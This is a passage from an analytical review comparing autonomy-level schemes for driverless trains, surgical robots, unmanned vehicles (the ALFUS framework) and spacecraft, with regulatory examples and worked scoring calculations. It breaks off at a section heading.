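The collision is the most relevant to the grades, because keeping trains apart is the system's task from GoA1 upwards. The regulator told MQWorld that its enquiries were focusing on how the signalling operated and whether the trains had adhered to it. According to OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment*, Rio Tinto replied that it was confident in its signalling, AutoHaul and its operating procedures. Mining Monthly called the moving train driverless, while the regulator called it only a "recovery train". If a person was driving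 it, that movement was not at GoA4.

Nobody was hurt in the 2023 and 2024 accidents. The reports came out before the investigations finished, so they do not establish whether the automation, the track or the wagons were at fault. They also give no accident rate to compare with that of ore trains with drivers. The record shows that GoA4 freight works as a regular service, but not whether it is safer or more dangerous than freight trains with drivers.

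### Do the grades at least describe staffing?

A defender of the grades could reply that they were only meant to describe staffing. GoA4 correctly describes an ore train, a metro train and a future main-line train that can all run with nobody on board, even if some of these jobs are much harder than others. This is useful to a railway planning its workforce. Danish State Railways, for example, has ordered 226 GoA4 trains for Copenhagen's suburban network and aims for full driverless operation in 2033, according to Railway News' *Siemens, Stadler Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal* (2026).

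The reply holds for planned services, but less well for the trials. The Dutch train had a safety driver, a supervisor and a test leader on board during its GoA4 runs, so the grade described the staffing the engineers were aiming for. In some tests, a remote driver in Utrecht, 116 km away, could also stop the train and drive it. Braakman and colleagues call this fallback "Remote GoA1". It has the same number as a train with a driver in the cab, although the remote driver depends on a video link.

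That link can be slow. In 92 remote-driving runs, Europe's Rail (2026) measured video delays of usually 150 to 200 milliseconds, but up to 1,200 milliseconds when the mobile network was saturated. At 80 km/h, a train travels about 27 metres in 1,200 milliseconds.

A main-line operator therefore needs to specify who is available remotely and what they can do, as well as who is on the train.

It also needs to state the conditions, which designers of unmanned vehicles score on a separate axis. "GoA4 at up to 34 km/h, by day and in good visibility, with a remote driver available" would be a much more useful description of the Dutch prototype than "GoA4" alone.

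## Surgical robots: a six-level scale adapted from cars

Surgical researchers adapted the car industry's scale so that a robot's grade depends on how much of the surgeon's planning and action it takes over. Railway grades depend largely on whether a train needs staff on board, a test that would not help much in surgery because a surgeon is in charge of every operation.

### From driving levels to surgical levels

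Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed the original scale in a 2017 editorial, *Medical robotics*. They cited the existing levels for cars and offered six for medical robots to start a discussion. At Level 0, a robot only follows the user's commands. Level 5 is a robot surgeon that needs no human, which they considered science fiction.

Yang and colleagues' argument was mainly about regulation. They expected the risk of a harmful malfunction to rise as robots made more decisions with less human oversight. At Level 5, and possibly at Level 4, a robot would also be practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. They suggested that the FDA could certify the safety of the robot's design while the medical profession licensed it, as it licenses human surgeons. The Register's *Accept for a second that robot surgeons exist* (2017) argued more simply that formal classes make it easier to work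 out how much scrutiny each robot needs.

Later versions fitted the scale more closely to surgery. Tamás Haidegger, a robotics researcher in Budapest, kept the six levels but renamed Level 3 "supervised autonomy". Nagy and Haidegger (2022) explain in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* that at Level 2 the surgeon has to notice and deal with anything that goes wrong. From Level 3 the robot must react to an unexpected event itself or ask the surgeon to take over.

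In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues wanted to match each level to particular surgical actions because they found the existing terms vague. They also distinguished automatic machines, which make small, predictable adjustments and fail if conditions change too much, from autonomous ones, which can replan their task.

The same level number means different things in surgery and driving. On the driving scale, the automation has primary control from Level 3 upwards, whereas Yang and colleagues considered the physician largely in control of a surgical robot up to Level 4. Attanasio and colleagues wrote that cars had reached Level 3 while commercial surgical robots remained at Level 0, but the difference between those numbers does not measure how far surgery was behind.

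Yang and colleagues recognized a deeper problem with the analogy, which is that driving is one activity, while the range of medical tasks, environments and risks is practically limitless. They warned that a Level 3 robot for home care and a Level 3 robot for surgery could need very different rules.

### Who plans, selects, executes and monitors

Lee and colleagues drew on all these versions for their own scale, Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics. They define the steps by four functions: generating possible plans, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Their definitions come to this:

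| Level | Generates plans | Selects a plan | Executes | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| 1: Robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot's help | Surgeon, with the robot's help |
| 2: Task autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot, for a specific preprogrammed task | Robot |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | Robot | Surgeon, who can revise the plan | Robot | Robot |
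| 4: High-level autonomy | Robot | Robot, with the surgeon's approval | Robot | Robot, which may ask the surgeon for help |
| 5: Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |

The surgeon may supervise at any level, so the last column does not mean that nobody is watching. Levels 3 and 4 also differ less than the table suggests. If a Level 3 robot proposes a plan and the surgeon accepts it unchanged, the operation starts much as it would at Level 4. The clearer difference comes later, because a Level 4 robot must be able to finish the procedure even if the surgeon never intervenes.

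Lee and colleagues grade each robot by its most autonomous capability. They place the Senhance system for keyhole surgery at Level 2 partly because it can move its own camera. Khanna, Raison and colleagues point out in *At the cutting edge* (2025) that such automation is a limited part of what the Level 2 machines do. For most of an operation with Senhance, the surgeon is using something much closer to a Level 1 robot.

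The IEC, which also publishes the railway grades, had described the same four functions in a technical report, *Medical electrical equipment* (2017). The report gives manufacturers guidance on managing risk and making devices usable. It includes three example methods (descriptive, binary and weighted) for classifying a device's "degree of autonomy". Its worked examples include two robots, one that reshapes bone and one that copies the surgeon's hand movements, and an automated defibrillator.

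Keeping the functions separate preserves information that a single scale loses. If either a person or a machine performs each of the four functions, there are sixteen possible allocations. If we ignore who helps or approves, the six levels in the table use only four of them. A robot that planned an operation and left the cutting to the surgeon would have no obvious place on the scale, but a manufacturer could easily describe it function by function.

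The disadvantage is that the results are harder to compare. *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019) notes that the IEC report provides no way to convert a degree of autonomy found by one method into its equivalent under another. Lee and colleagues also criticise the report for focusing on technical metrics and neglecting how surgeons and robots interact. That seems too harsh, since the report has sections on the operator's situation awareness, reaction time and ability to detect a malfunction.

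### Three robots on the scale

The da Vinci system, made by Intuitive Surgical, is at Level 1. The surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and instruments inside the patient reproduce the movements. Chinzei explains that the system can cancel out a tremor but generates no movements of its own. Lee and colleagues count this filtering as assistance, although Yang and colleagues put remotely operated robots at Level 0. By 2022, according to Nagy and Haidegger, hospitals had installed almost 7,000 of these systems and used them in more than 10 million procedures.

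AquaBeam, from Procept BioRobotics, is at Level 2. It treats an enlarged prostate by removing tissue with a high-pressure jet of water. The surgeon marks the outline of the tissue on an ultrasound image, and the robot then performs the removal by itself. This is more independent than anything da Vinci does, but the robot only carries out a plan whose limits the surgeon has defined, so Lee and colleagues do not put it any higher. (Khanna and colleagues do, at Level 3.)

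TSolution One, from Think Surgical, is the bone-milling robot that the FDA regards as having no autonomy. Lee and colleagues place it at Level 3 because its software designs a procedure for each patient's anatomy, which the robot carries out once the surgeon approves it. The surgeon chooses where the implant goes, so the grade depends on treating the cutting path as the plan. The definition of Level 3 also includes monitoring the surgical environment and updating the strategy, but Lee and colleagues' summary of TSolution One doesn't mention any updating.

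### What the FDA had cleared by 2023

To see how many robots had reached each level, Lee and colleagues searched FDA databases for devices cleared between 2015 and 2023. They screened 37,981 records, read 6,445 reports in full and identified 49 surgical robots.

| Level | Robots | With clinical data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | – |

Of the other two Level 3 robots, one takes prostate biopsies and the other extracts hair follicles for transplants. Of the 49 robots, 44 reached the market because their makers showed that they were similar to an existing device. Only 19 had accompanying data from clinical testing. Six of the seven higher-level robots had such data, compared with fewer than one in three at Level 1, though seven robots are too few to infer a policy from.

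Lee and colleagues say their review highlights "trends toward greater autonomy", but their figures give this little support. Of the 34 robots first cleared in 2015 or later, four (12%) were above Level 1, compared with three (20%) of the 15 older robots. The comparison is rough because the older group includes only robots that received a further clearance during the search period, but it does not show a rise. The newest Level 3 robot dates from 2015.

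The review also found little connection between a robot's level and its use of machine learning. Only two of the 49 robots, Senhance and Brainlab's Cirq, had machine learning in their FDA submissions, and neither was at Level 3. Marketing for the hair-transplant robot mentions artificial intelligence, but the robot's FDA summary does not.

### How the FDA decides without levels

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and has so far put every surgical robot in Class II, for moderate risk. Lee and colleagues trace this classification to AESOP, a voice-controlled holder for a surgical camera, which in 1993 became the first surgical robot the agency cleared.

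There are three main routes to the market:

- **510(k) clearance:** the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, its "predicate". Laboratory and other non-clinical tests are often enough.
- **De Novo classification:** the device has no predicate, so the FDA classifies it by its risk. Later devices can then use it as their predicate. AquaBeam took this route.
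- **Premarket approval:** this is the most demanding route, for Class III devices.

Yang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which bringing a device to market cost an average of about $31 million through the 510(k) route and $94 million through premarket approval. The reported times were 10 months and 54 months, respectively. These are not comparable, because the first runs from the initial filing to clearance and the second from the company's first contact with the FDA until the device reaches the market.

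The FDA cleared all three Level 3 robots through its 510(k) process. Its *Product Classification* places hip-milling robots, for instance, in a category regulated as "stereotaxic instruments" and assigned to neurology. The category's definition covers "robotically controlled end effectors" (here, cutters) "under user supervision", although the FDA tells patients in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that a robotically-assisted surgical device "is not actually a robot".

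The FDA's preferred term fits da Vinci better and also has commercial value. Attanasio and colleagues report that, because the surgeon has complete control, Intuitive Surgical has been able to argue that the surgeon is wholly responsible unless the equipment fails. By 2016, only two of more than 3,000 lawsuits against the company had reached trial. The international safety standard for surgical robots avoids the word "robot" for a similar reason. Chinzei, who led the project, explains that the drafters wanted to emphasise that the equipment assists surgeons rather than replacing them.

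In practice, a clearance specifies in some detail what a robot is for. The MIRA system, a miniature robot that the FDA classified in 2024, is for freeing the colon during keyhole surgery to remove part of it. Innolitics' *DEN230025*, a digest of the FDA's decision, adds that patients must be adults at least 1.52 metres tall who weigh at least 45 kg. This resembles function-by-function approval, but the limits mostly describe the operation and the patient. The FDA also clears robots for operations that surgeons commonly perform on cancer patients, such as hysterectomy, without authorising any robot specifically to treat cancer. It based those clearances on 30 days of follow-up, which is too short to show whether a cancer returns.

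A weakness of the predicate system is that autonomy can increase a little with each clearance. One robot might steady the surgeon's hand, the next might also move the camera, and a third might also make a cut. Each could be similar enough to its predecessor to be cleared, even though the third is very different from the first. This is known as predicate creep, and Lee and colleagues cite research that has found it in surgical robotics.

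### Should the rules follow the levels?

Lee and colleagues want regulators to take account of autonomy levels in at least two ways. Levels could help define when a new robot is equivalent to an old one, and each level could have its own standards for surgical practice. Lee and colleagues also report speculation that Level 4 and 5 robots would fall into Class III, and they worry that this would shut out smaller companies.

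But they concede that risk is "ultimately procedure-specific". In their review, the hair-transplant robot is at Level 3, while robots for heart surgery are at Level 1. A serious error by the hair-transplant robot would usually be much less dangerous, so a regulator who set the risk class by level would wrongly put it in a higher class than the heart-surgery robots.

According to the IEC's technical report, risk does not necessarily rise or fall with the level of autonomy. Chinzei considers this one of the report's most important messages. The report holds that autonomy adds no new kinds of hazard to existing ones such as cuts and burns, but can create new ways for hazards to arise. A surgeon who only watches may lose track of what the machine is doing, as pilots have in fatal air accidents.

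Training standards could still reasonably vary by level, which would be a more modest use of the scale. Supervising a robot takes different skills from operating one, whether the patient is having a hip replacement or a hair transplant. Khanna and colleagues say surgeons will need training to recognise a robot's error and take over, and surgical teams must be able to convert to manual surgery.

Levels are a less convincing remedy for predicate creep. A move from Level 1 to Level 2 clearly calls for new evidence, but a robot can also change significantly within a level. Senhance, which moves a camera, and AquaBeam, which removes tissue, are both at Level 2, so a maker could add automated cutting to a camera-moving robot without changing its level. Comparing the old and new robots function by function would reveal the change.

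Some surgeons would start from risk instead. *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a working draft by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, proposes three tiers. Training simulators are low-risk, systems that guide a surgeon during an operation are moderate-risk, and anything that can initiate an irreversible action by itself is high-risk. The last criterion is useful because it combines autonomy with its consequences. However, risk tiers would also need careful definitions. The draft puts some semi-autonomous tools in the middle tier and others in the top one, and it lists MIRA as high-risk even though the surgeon controls its instruments and the FDA put it in Class II.

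### Research robots that operate on soft tissue

Research prototypes are more autonomous than the robots on the market, particularly with soft tissue, which moves and stretches as the robot works on it. The best-known prototype, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), was built to stitch together two ends of bowel. In an early version, the surgeon drew the line of the join and STAR worked out where to put each stitch. Attanasio and colleagues rate this version Level 2 and report that, on artificial tissue, STAR was five times faster than a surgeon using a robot and nine times faster than one working by hand.

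The later version of STAR performed keyhole surgery on live pigs in 2022. One arm holds a suturing tool and another holds a pair of cameras. A neural network tracks the tissue using near-infrared markers, the robot times its movements to the animal's breathing, and a force sensor controls the thread's tension. The surgeon chooses among the robot's suturing plans and can modify them, so Khanna and colleagues place it at Level 3. They describe its results as comparable to those of manual keyhole surgery. But its dependence on markers was a serious limitation. A Johns Hopkins University announcement, carried in Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*, acknowledged that STAR needed specially marked tissue, a highly controlled environment and a rigid plan.

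A Johns Hopkins team that included STAR's leader, Axel Krieger, then tried a different design. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learned to do part of a gallbladder removal by imitating people. It has two layers. The upper one interprets the scene and gives an instruction in words, either for the next task or for a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. The lower one turns the instruction into movements. To teach the robot to recover, people put it in bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and demonstrated how to get out of them.

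According to the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), the robot was trained on about 18,000 demonstrations using more than 30 pig gallbladders. It then succeeded on all eight gallbladders it had not seen, with no human intervention. It also coped with red dye that simulated blood, although its training data included no such dye.

Recovering from errors matters because the procedure is long, with 17 tasks according to The Robot Report. If a robot got each task right 99% of the time and could never recover from a mistake, it would finish all 17 only about 84% of the time (0.99 to the power of 17). In one test, the robot's clip applier moved to clip both of the gallbladder's tubes at once, and the upper layer corrected it.

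Eight successes are impressive but can't establish that the robot is safe. A robot that failed in three out of ten operations would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The organs came from dead pigs, so there was no breathing or real bleeding, and the robot performed only the clipping and cutting steps.

Kim and colleagues claim "step-level autonomy" but do not give a level number in their summary. The system is hard to place on the scale of Lee and colleagues, who assume that there is a plan for the surgeon to select or approve before the robot starts. This robot instead decides what to do as it goes along. In the experiments, it performed all four functions itself, as a Level 5 robot would, but only for part of one operation.

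*ArthroCut* (2026) uses a learned policy to cut bone for knee replacements, and breaks the policy's actions into basic movements that can be verified. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), on removing part of a kidney, counts only three earlier studies in which a robot autonomously removed a three-dimensional, tumour-like mass, and says autonomous surgery is still largely confined to academic research. According to the *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026), participants expected autonomous surgery to move beyond research first for bones and the brain, where the anatomy is rigid and surgeons can plan from scans.

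A more widely reported event came in July 2026, when humanoid robots from the University of California San Diego operated on two pigs. *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026) could give the impression from its headline that the robots worked alone, but the article explains that surgeons controlled them remotely. This was not an advance in autonomy. The robots would be at Level 1 on the surgical scale, although a scale based on who is present, like the one for railways, would have put them near the top.

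To compare prototypes like these, Nagy and Haidegger add two more scales, one for the surgical environment and one for the difficulty of the task. Each runs from 1 to 5. STAR's work on live pigs would score 5 for environment, because the animal breathes and moves, and 4 for task, the score they give to suturing. The gallbladder robot is harder to score because organs outside the body are one of their examples of environment 4, but cutting through tissue is a feature of environment 5. Nagy and Haidegger took the idea of three separate scores from the ALFUS framework for unmanned vehicles.

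## Unmanned vehicles: scoring mission, environment and human independence separately

A scale based only on human help would rank a robot that crosses an empty car park unaided above one that needs occasional help on rubble, even though a rescue team would prefer the second robot for delivering supplies. Huang makes the same point about a washing machine, which nobody calls highly autonomous just because it needs no help during a wash.

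Unmanned vehicles range from bomb-disposal robots to aircraft and underwater craft, so their jobs vary widely in difficulty. The ALFUS framework therefore gives separate scores for a vehicle's mission, its environment and its independence from people.

### Three axes

The ALFUS working group first met in July 2003 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where people from more than 20 government organisations described the vehicles they wanted to measure. In *Toward a Generic Model for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, Huang, Messina and Albus (2003) applied similar factors at three tiers, the subsystem, the whole system and the system of systems. The group had held 17 workshops by the end of 2007, and it published a first version of the full framework with many questions still open.

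Mission complexity rises with the number of subtasks, decisions and vehicles. Assessors also consider how closely the vehicles must collaborate, how much of the mission they can perform without an advance plan, and how well they need to understand the situation.

To score environmental complexity, assessors first divide the number of moves open to the vehicle by the number that would serve its mission. In a flat, empty field every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If only two of eight possible directions are safe, it is 4, and if none is safe, it is infinite. Huang recognises that the ratio misses some kinds of difficulty. A railway and a tunnel through rubble can both have a ratio of 1, though the tunnel is much harder to get through. Assessors therefore also consider clearances (a bridge only 5% wider than the vehicle counts as "highly restrictive"), how quickly the surroundings change,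 and how well the vehicle can recognise what is in them.

Human independence is the most familiar axis. Two of its metrics are the percentage of the mission during which an operator interacts with the vehicle and the percentage of the plan that people prepared. Another concerns what the operator controls, from individual motors to the choice of mission. The rest cover the operator's workload and the vehicle's ability to work out whom to contact and what to tell them.

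The working group calls the three scores together "contextual autonomous capability". This describes which missions a vehicle can perform, in which environments, and with how much independence. The group first called this combination the "level of autonomy", but later used that phrase only for the human-independence axis. A reader therefore learns little from an ALFUS "autonomy level 8" without also knowing the vehicle's mission and environment.

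### From task scores to a profile

Assessors choose the relevant metrics and give each a weight. They break the mission into subtasks, score the smallest ones, and average those scores up through the larger subtasks until the whole mission has one score on each axis. If a subtask has metric scores *s*₁, *s*₂, … with weights *w*₁, *w*₂, …, its weighted average is (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …).

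Invented scores out of 10 for the two robots show how this works. Each mission has two subtasks, crossing the site and finding the drop-off point. Every metric and subtask has a weight of one. Until it had better guidelines, the group allowed only weights of one, or zero for irrelevant metrics.

On the rubble, the operator steers for 20% of the crossing, which scores 8 on a linear scale, and plans 60% of the route, which scores 4. The robot's independence while crossing is therefore (8 + 4) / 2 = 6. The other scores in the table are averages of the same kind.

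| Robot and task | Mission | Environment | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car park robot, crossing | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Car park robot, finding the drop-off point | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Car park robot, whole mission | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Rubble robot, crossing | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Rubble robot, finding the drop-off point | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Rubble robot, whole mission | 4 | 7 | 7 |

The robots' profiles are 4-2-10 and 4-7-7. An assessor could go one step further and average each profile into a single index, though Huang reports a general consensus in the group that such a number is oversimplified. The ranking of these two robots depends on the weights:

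| Weights for mission, environment, independence | Car park robot | Rubble robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 5.33 | 6.00 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 4.50 | 6.25 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 6.50 | 6.25 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 7.00 | 5.50 |

With equal weights, the rubble robot ranks first. Doubling the weight on independence puts the car park robot ahead, as does any weight more than about 1.67 times that of each other axis. The last row uses only zeros and ones, so the ranking can reverse even under the group's restricted weights if someone decides the environment is irrelevant.

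The group had not settled the arithmetic, as its own example of a scoring tool shows. The example scores one subtask of a reconnaissance mission at 6 and 8 on two metrics, with weights of 1 and 1.2, and calculates (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. This divides by the number of metrics, whereas an ordinary weighted average would divide by the total weight of 2.2 and give about 7.1. With these weights, two perfect tens would produce 11 on a ten-point scale. Huang leaves open whether weights should add up to a fixed total. Vehicles scored with the same weights can still be ranked, but two programmes with different weights could not compare their scores.

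Averages can also hide a serious weakness. A vehicle that perceives its surroundings poorly can't make much use of sophisticated tactics. If it scores 2 for perception and 8 for tactics, the average of 5 is too high, and Huang suggests using the lower score in such cases.

### A summary scale with gaps

For people who want a quicker description, the framework includes a scale from 0 to 10. Its descriptions, somewhat shortened, are these:

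| Level | Mission | Environment | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simplest tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |
| 1–3 | Tasks for one subsystem | Static and simple, with low risks | Makes decisions and sets waypoints; interacts for 66–95% of the time |
| 4–6 | Tasks for one vehicle, with limited real-time planning | Changing but simple, with medium risks | Approves decisions and sets tactical goals; interacts for 36–65% of the time |
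| 7–9 | Missions for a team of vehicles | Fast-changing, complex and hostile | Sets strategic goals; interacts for 6–35% of the time |
| 10 | Missions for several teams, planned entirely in real time | Least margin for error | Almost no interaction |

Baker and Phillips (2025) point out in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* that the scheme really has five levels. An operator could not tell from these descriptions whether a rescue robot belonged at level 7 or level 9. The rows also pair hard missions with hard environments and independence, although the two robots above show that these may not go together. Each programme was supposed to define its own overall levels from the three columns.

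An appendix explores filling the gaps by scoring each axis from 0 to 3 and adding the scores to get a level from 0 to 9, with level 10 reserved as an ultimate goal. Level 6 could then mean 2+2+2 or 3+3+0, so a vehicle with middling scores throughout would share a level with a remotely controlled one on a very hard mission in a very hard environment. Huang offered this as a hypothesis and said the group still had to investigate whether the sum was useful. But *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models* (2019) presents it simply as the way to obtain an ALFUS level.

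### Problems the working group acknowledged

The group acknowledged that it had not solved the problem of overlapping axes. Mission and environment overlap especially, because a mission always takes place somewhere. In the example, assessors might decide that rubble also makes the delivery mission more complex and raise the rubble robot's mission score from 4 to 7. They would then be counting the rubble twice, and with independence weighted double, the robot's index would rise from 6.25 to 7, back above the car park robot's 6.5. The group considered merging the two axes but kept them separate to make sure people thought about both.

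Members also disagreed about whether a mission's complexity depends on who performs it. Some argued that the complexity changes as the machine takes over, because people and machines break a task down differently. Others held that a mission's requirements are the same whoever carries it out. The two positions would produce different scores for a vehicle that its operator sometimes drives by hand.

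Some scores depend on the vehicle as well as its surroundings. A large ground vehicle can cross a wide ditch that would stop a small one, but it may be too wide for a narrow bridge, so neither is clearly better on difficult terrain. Huang gives a more extreme example, asking whether an ant and a fully autonomous vehicle have the same level of autonomy. Both might score 10 for independence, so the comparison would be meaningless without considering their missions and environments. The group considered comparing vehicles only within categories such as aircraft or small ground robots, but had no rule for how narrow the categories should be.

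Many metrics also lacked a usable scale. For example, operator workload had the values low, medium and high, but the group was still considering whether to measure it by the number of screens, mouse clicks or how long operators could look away. The group had draft ranges for obstacle density, but no formula for turning them into a score.

Huang warns that making a vehicle's score reflect every mission it performs in every environment "would require an enormous amount of effort". The framework lists nine metrics for missions, five for human independence and three groups of metrics for environments. By a rough calculation, scoring a mission with 20 subtasks on all 17 would take 340 judgments, and ten such missions in five environments would take 17,000. Assessors could leave out irrelevant metrics, but they would need to justify those choices.

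### Who used ALFUS

The group's terminology spread faster than its scoring method. By 2007, two standards from ASTM International, a Pentagon safety guide and a Department of Homeland Security programme for rescue robots had adopted or referred to it. Huang took such adoption as proof that the framework was achieving its aim of a common language. It was much weaker evidence for the metrics, which were still changing.

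The group worked most closely with the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which then involved the Pentagon's largest family of robots. The programme's lead contractor used the framework's definitions to set out five autonomy levels: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous. These levels describe only the human-independence axis and form an ordered list much like a single scale.

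Some later work did use the three axes for testing. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), for small drones in underground and cramped indoor spaces, scores mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence separately and also gives a combined score. The scores use data from the handbook's other tests, which reduces the extra work. The *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023) lets users add or remove features on each axis to suit their mission. This is sensible for one buyer comparing several drones, but buyers who chose different features could not compare results with each other.

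The Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, objected in its 2022 briefing *Beyond Pixie Dust* that ALFUS "does not specifically address unmanned aircraft systems" and wanted the Air Force to have its own framework. ALFUS does explicitly cover aircraft, and Air Force researchers helped write it, so the objection was probably that its categories weren't specific to flying.

### The Air Force's control levels

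Bruce Clough of the Air Force Research Laboratory had already proposed eleven levels for measuring how autonomous an unmanned aircraft is. As Baker and Phillips describe them, levels 0 to 5 are for a single aircraft and levels 6 to 10 are for groups. Clough considered perception, decision-making and communication at the lower levels. The higher levels use the stages of the "OODA loop", a military model of decision-making in which a person or machine observes, orients, decides and acts.

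These levels track whether aircraft can work together, which would matter to a buyer of drone fleets. But the scale stops measuring individual aircraft at level 5, so an aircraft that could fly a very difficult mission alone would rank below a cooperating group with an easier job. Clough's scale includes the number of aircraft, one kind of mission complexity, in its single list of levels, while ALFUS would score it on a separate axis.

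*Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) reports that a Pentagon task force recommended in 2012 that the department abandon levels of autonomy. Yet Baker and Phillips, sponsored by the same Air Force laboratory, have since proposed a single list of six levels for spacecraft. Their intended audience includes lawmakers and the general public, for whom a short list modelled on the car industry's is a reasonable choice. They leave complexity to future work, saying that none of the schemes they reviewed addresses it explicitly. That is wrong about ALFUS, because two of its three axes measure complexity.

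### NASA's tool for choosing a level for each function

Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center, wanted to determine how autonomous each part of a planned spacecraft should be. They were designing flight-management software for the Orbital Space Plane, a proposed vehicle that would sometimes fly with a crew and sometimes without one. In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (2003), they complained that researchers had mostly tested finished systems and assumed that more autonomy was always better.

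Each software function is assigned to one of the four stages of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Each stage has its own scale from 1, where a human does everything, to 8, where the computer does everything and shows the human nothing. On the scale for acting, the computer needs a person's approval at level 3. At level 5 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and at level 6 it acts first and allows an override afterwards.

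To choose a level, designers answer 35 questions about a function. One group sets a trust limit, based on factors such as how well people understand the function and how often something unexpected might happen. The other sets a cost-benefit limit, covering the time available, the function's importance to safety and the amount of software needed. The designers then use the lower limit. For deciding whether to abort a launch on the pad, the trust limit was 5.84 and the cost-benefit limit 6.50, so the trust limit applied. For diagnosing the effects of a degraded system in orbit, the limits were 4.71 and 2.88, so designers would have trusted more automation than was worth building.

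Taking the minimum is a good rule here, because an operator who distrusts a function won't benefit from its efficiency. Designers can also use it to decide what to work on. More testing and training might raise the first limit, while cheaper software might raise the second.

Proud and colleagues had not calibrated the questionnaire, so a result of 5 did not necessarily match level 5 on the scale, and they recommended using the results only to compare functions. In their data for 137 functions, 29 of the 30 that involve observing received a trust limit of exactly 4.00, which suggests that the questions barely distinguished between them. The broad pattern was still plausible, because functions used during ascent, when a person has little time to react, tended to receive higher levels than those used in orbit.

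Proud and colleagues concluded that a system "cannot be defined by autonomous or not autonomous", only by the level of autonomy of each function. NASA's tool is as detailed as function-by-function approval, but it helps designers decide what to build and does not authorize the use of the resulting system.

### Europe's levels for spacecraft

European space agencies and companies write their common standards through a body called ECSS. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), which replaced ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2008), is for specifying the on-board functions of unmanned spacecraft, and one of its aims is to help suppliers prepare bids. It has four levels for carrying out a normal mission:

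- E1: controllers on the ground run the mission in real time, and the spacecraft has only a limited ability to deal with safety problems.
- E2: the spacecraft follows a schedule of commands prepared on the ground.
- E3: the spacecraft responds to events and can run stored procedures.
- E4: the spacecraft receives goals and can replan its mission to meet them.

These levels are easier to apply than ALFUS scores because each refers to a particular capability. A buyer can check whether a spacecraft has an on-board schedule without having to weight any scores. ECSS also has two levels for data storage, D1 for essential data and D2 for all mission data, and does not combine them with the other four. A spacecraft could therefore be E2 and D2, which means it follows a fixed plan but can store everything it collects while out of contact.

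ECSS has requirements separate from the E levels for how long a spacecraft must be able to operate on its own, and each mission fills in its own numbers. For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends that a spacecraft in safe mode should survive without contact for at least ten days longer than the longest solar conjunction, when the Sun interferes with communication. Controllers keep the final authority even at high E levels. They must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off, and a spacecraft at any level needs their command to leave safe mode.

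### What a profile is worth to a buyer or tester

The best use of a multi-axis profile is to set a minimum on each axis. Suppose the rescue team requires at least 4 for mission, 6 for environment and 6 for independence. The rubble robot, at 4-7-7, qualifies. The car park robot, at 4-2-10, fails on environment, and its perfect independence score cannot make up for that. The team does not have to weigh independence against environmental difficulty, the step that made the single index so unstable. Huang suggests a similar use in assessing risk, which should increase as the vehicle's capabilities fall further short of the mission's requirements.

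Even a profile can hide important differences between subtasks. The rubble robot's overall 7 for independence combines an 8 for finding the drop-off point with a 6 for the crossing. If its radio link is likely to fail during the crossing, the buyer should use the 6, and so needs the subtask scores as well.

Separate scores help testers explain poor results. If a drone needs constant help, the scores can show whether it struggles everywhere or only in cluttered spaces. Testers can also change one thing at a time, and NIST has built test courses of adjustable difficulty for rescue robots. They still need to know whether a score predicts performance. *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* (Durst, Gray and colleagues, 2014) compared a calculated score with field tests for a drone tracking a target. That comparison covers only one drone on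 one kind of mission, and a buyer would want similar evidence for the missions it has in mind.

There is also no agreement on which axes to use. Huang and Messina (2009) proposed a framework for measuring performance that kept mission and environment but made the system's own capabilities the third axis. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* instead uses the relationship between human and machine, the machine's complexity, and the type of decision it makes. The last is a useful addition for weapons. ALFUS counts risk among its mission metrics, but averaging could give similar scores to a robot that chooses a route and one that chooses a target.

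For most purchases, full ALFUS scoring is probably too much work for what it adds. A buyer could get much of the benefit by choosing a few realistic missions and environments, testing every candidate vehicle on them, and recording how much human help each vehicle needed. The buyer would not have to score the difficulty of terrain such as rubble, but the results would apply only to the missions and environments tested.

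## Unmanned vehicles: the case for dropping levels and regulating by risk

The US Department of Defense paid for many studies of autonomy levels, but in 2012 its advisory Defense Science Board told it to abandon the levels. The board's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, came from a task force that wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy. The task force found that the forces neglected proven functions such as automatic landing and automatic return after a lost radio link, and it thought the levels were part of the reason.

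### What levels do to design and procurement

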